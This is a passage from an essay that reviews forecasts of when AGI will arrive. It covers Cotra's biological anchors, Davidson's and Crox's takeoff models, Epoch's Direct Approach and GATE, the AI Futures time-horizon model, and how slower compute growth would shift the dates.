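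The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and that none of them simply raised the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The model had enough uncertain inputs to produce an earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled getting a median of around 2030 when he put his preferred values into Cotra's spreadsheet. A critic asked why he did not admit that his intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

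Nobody can prove what influenced Cotra, and she had described social pressures in both directions. She worried that a large change to her forecast would make her earlier work look unreasonable. But most of her friends expected AGI soon, and she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. Social pressure could explain either a late forecast or an early one, so that explanation is hard to test. The objection that the inputs were too loose doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

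The least constrained of them was the amount of compute AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating this was always the hard part and that Cotra got it wrong. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that her comparisons of natural and human designs had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

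Cotra had relied on a margin of error wide enough to absorb ten years of algorithmic progress. Ten years of progress amounts to 1.2 orders of magnitude at the rate she assumed, but 4.8 at a threefold yearly gain, which is too much for that margin to absorb. Correcting the rate therefore makes the forecast earlier, but it also makes the comparison with the brain less informative than she thought.

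### Models that kept the brain and models that dropped it

The forecasters who followed Cotra first added to her model and later replaced the part that came from biology. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model of how AI might speed up its own development. He kept Cotra's approach to estimating the training compute required, which he put at about 10^36 FLOP for an AI that could do every job, using the methods of the time. He calculated spending, chips and algorithms from the money and research effort that went into each, whereas Cotra had extended trend lines. In his model, as AI takes over more tasks, it attracts investment and does some of the research, so progress accelerates.

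Davidson also estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of economically valuable tasks to being able to do all of them. He estimated that this would require about four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He based this estimate partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size, so the model used biological evidence a second time. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's 2023 review, gives the result as about three years and puts the median date for AGI at 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's original estimate.

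John Crox reran Davidson's model in *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025). Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch's data showed about twelvefold growth. (Alexander's retrospective says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth, but 2.5-fold fits Cotra's rates after 2025 better, since annual factors of 1.32 for prices, 1.41 for spending and 1.32 to 1.41 for algorithms multiply to about 2.5.) Using Epoch's numbers, with no other change, moved the model's forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

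Crox then replaced Davidson's requirement with his own estimate. He guessed that the systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's scale, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, and 2.5% is a little over half an order of magnitude above the 1% level. Adding the remaining 5.4 orders of magnitude to 10^27 gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in some scenarios, Crox reported a mean of 2030, with 2026 for his most aggressive scenario and 2035 for the conservative one.

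His estimate starts from what existing AI can do, which is better than starting from a brain. But he conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, and the estimate still relies on Davidson's scale for the gap between existing AI and full automation. The aggressive date is almost certainly wrong, since it would require the whole economy to be automated before the end of the year.

Epoch AI took the brain out altogether in its Direct Approach of 2023, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed. They asked how much training a model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. The scaling laws give a model's loss, and part of that loss is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, the excess loss, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text:

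tokens needed to detect the machine = evidence the judge requires ÷ excess loss per token

A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100), or about 4.6, units of evidence. That takes about 18 tokens if the excess loss is 0.25, and 1,000 if it is 0.0046. If the excess fell by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute, getting from 18 tokens to 1,000 would take about eleven such increases. Real judges are far less perceptive than perfect ones, so fooling them takes less compute.

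The Direct Approach is closer to the kind of measure Muehlhauser had wanted than a brain estimate is, because a model that could write whole scientific papers as people do would presumably know how to do much of the science. Epoch treated the result as a rough upper limit, since an AI might do useful research without imitating human writers perfectly. But a model can write a convincing report of an experiment without being able to run a laboratory or recover from its own mistakes over several weeks.

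Epoch's 2025 GATE model returned to Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement. Its main addition was to calculate how much people would choose to invest in computing as AI takes over more work, instead of assuming how spending will change.

AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, bases the compute requirement in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) on METR's time horizons instead of on the brain. The forecasters choose the time horizon that a system would need to reach a milestone, then estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The model also allows for AI speeding up AI research. The group describes the model as the latest step in a tradition that began with Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg (and repeats the mistaken claim that Moravec predicted AGI for 2010).

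The AI Futures Project defines the milestone, an "Automated Coder", as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A simplified version shows what the forecast depends on. METR found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and growth sped up around 2024. Suppose the best system had a horizon of six hours at the start of 2026.

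| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if it doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | 4.7 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| Six months of work (1,000 hours) | 7.4 | early 2029 | mid-2030 |

The date again depends on the logarithm of a requirement that nobody knows. Forecasters now ask how long a task an AI must be able to finish before it can replace programmers, instead of how much computation the brain does. The new question is better because the answer concerns the work itself and forecasters can test it as horizons lengthen. But METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, may be easier than the work of a real software team. In that case, a company could have a system with a one-month horizon and still need its engineers.

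### If compute growth slows

The growth in time horizons has accompanied very fast growth in compute, though time horizons may look independent of hardware. In a simple model linking the two, the horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. If all these quantities have grown exponentially, the horizon's growth rate should rise and fall in proportion to that of compute.

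Physical training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If growth slowed to twofold a year, horizons would double about every fifteen months instead of every seven. In the example above, a one-month horizon would then arrive at the start of 2032 instead of late 2028.

This result assumes that AI systems can't keep improving algorithms without more computers to run experiments on. Davidson's and AI Futures' models both include some automation of research, which would reduce the slowdown. If automated researchers could make large algorithmic improvements with a fixed number of chips, growth might not slow at all.

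The question matters because spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. At a fourfold rate, Anthropic's spending would pass $300 billion a year in early 2028. That is roughly 1% of American GDP, Cotra's ceiling for a single training run. Crox thought training compute could keep growing until about 2030, after which each leading company would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

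Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* summarises a study of possible bottlenecks up to 2030, including electricity and data, and concludes that developers can probably overcome each of them. Google DeepMind commissioned the study, which is a reason for some caution. Even if the study is right, it shows only that rapid growth can probably continue for a few more years. Forecasters who expect AGI in the 2040s still have to explain what will drive progress once spending levels off, though those who expect it before 2030 can mostly ignore that question.

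### Forecasts in late 2026

In a mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Its forecasters' estimates had previously moved in both directions. Eli Lifland's median forecast for an AI at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and, after corrections to an earlier model, 2033 in July 2025.

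Some people still expect AGI much later. In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the people still giving dates beyond the 2040s expected current methods to eventually fail. Forecasters also predict different things, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff Speeds Update*, 2025 | AI able to do all economic tasks | 2030 (mean) |
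| Lifland, July 2025 | at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work | 2033 |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | about 2040 |

A date can also leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The forecaster then thinks AGI has only a 40% chance, half of 80%, of arriving by 2050. Someone could also agree with AI Futures about coding and still expect AGI around 2050. An AI might replace programmers in 2029 and take another twenty years to outperform good lawyers, teachers and managers. But anyone who expects this has to think that automating AI research will speed it up very little.
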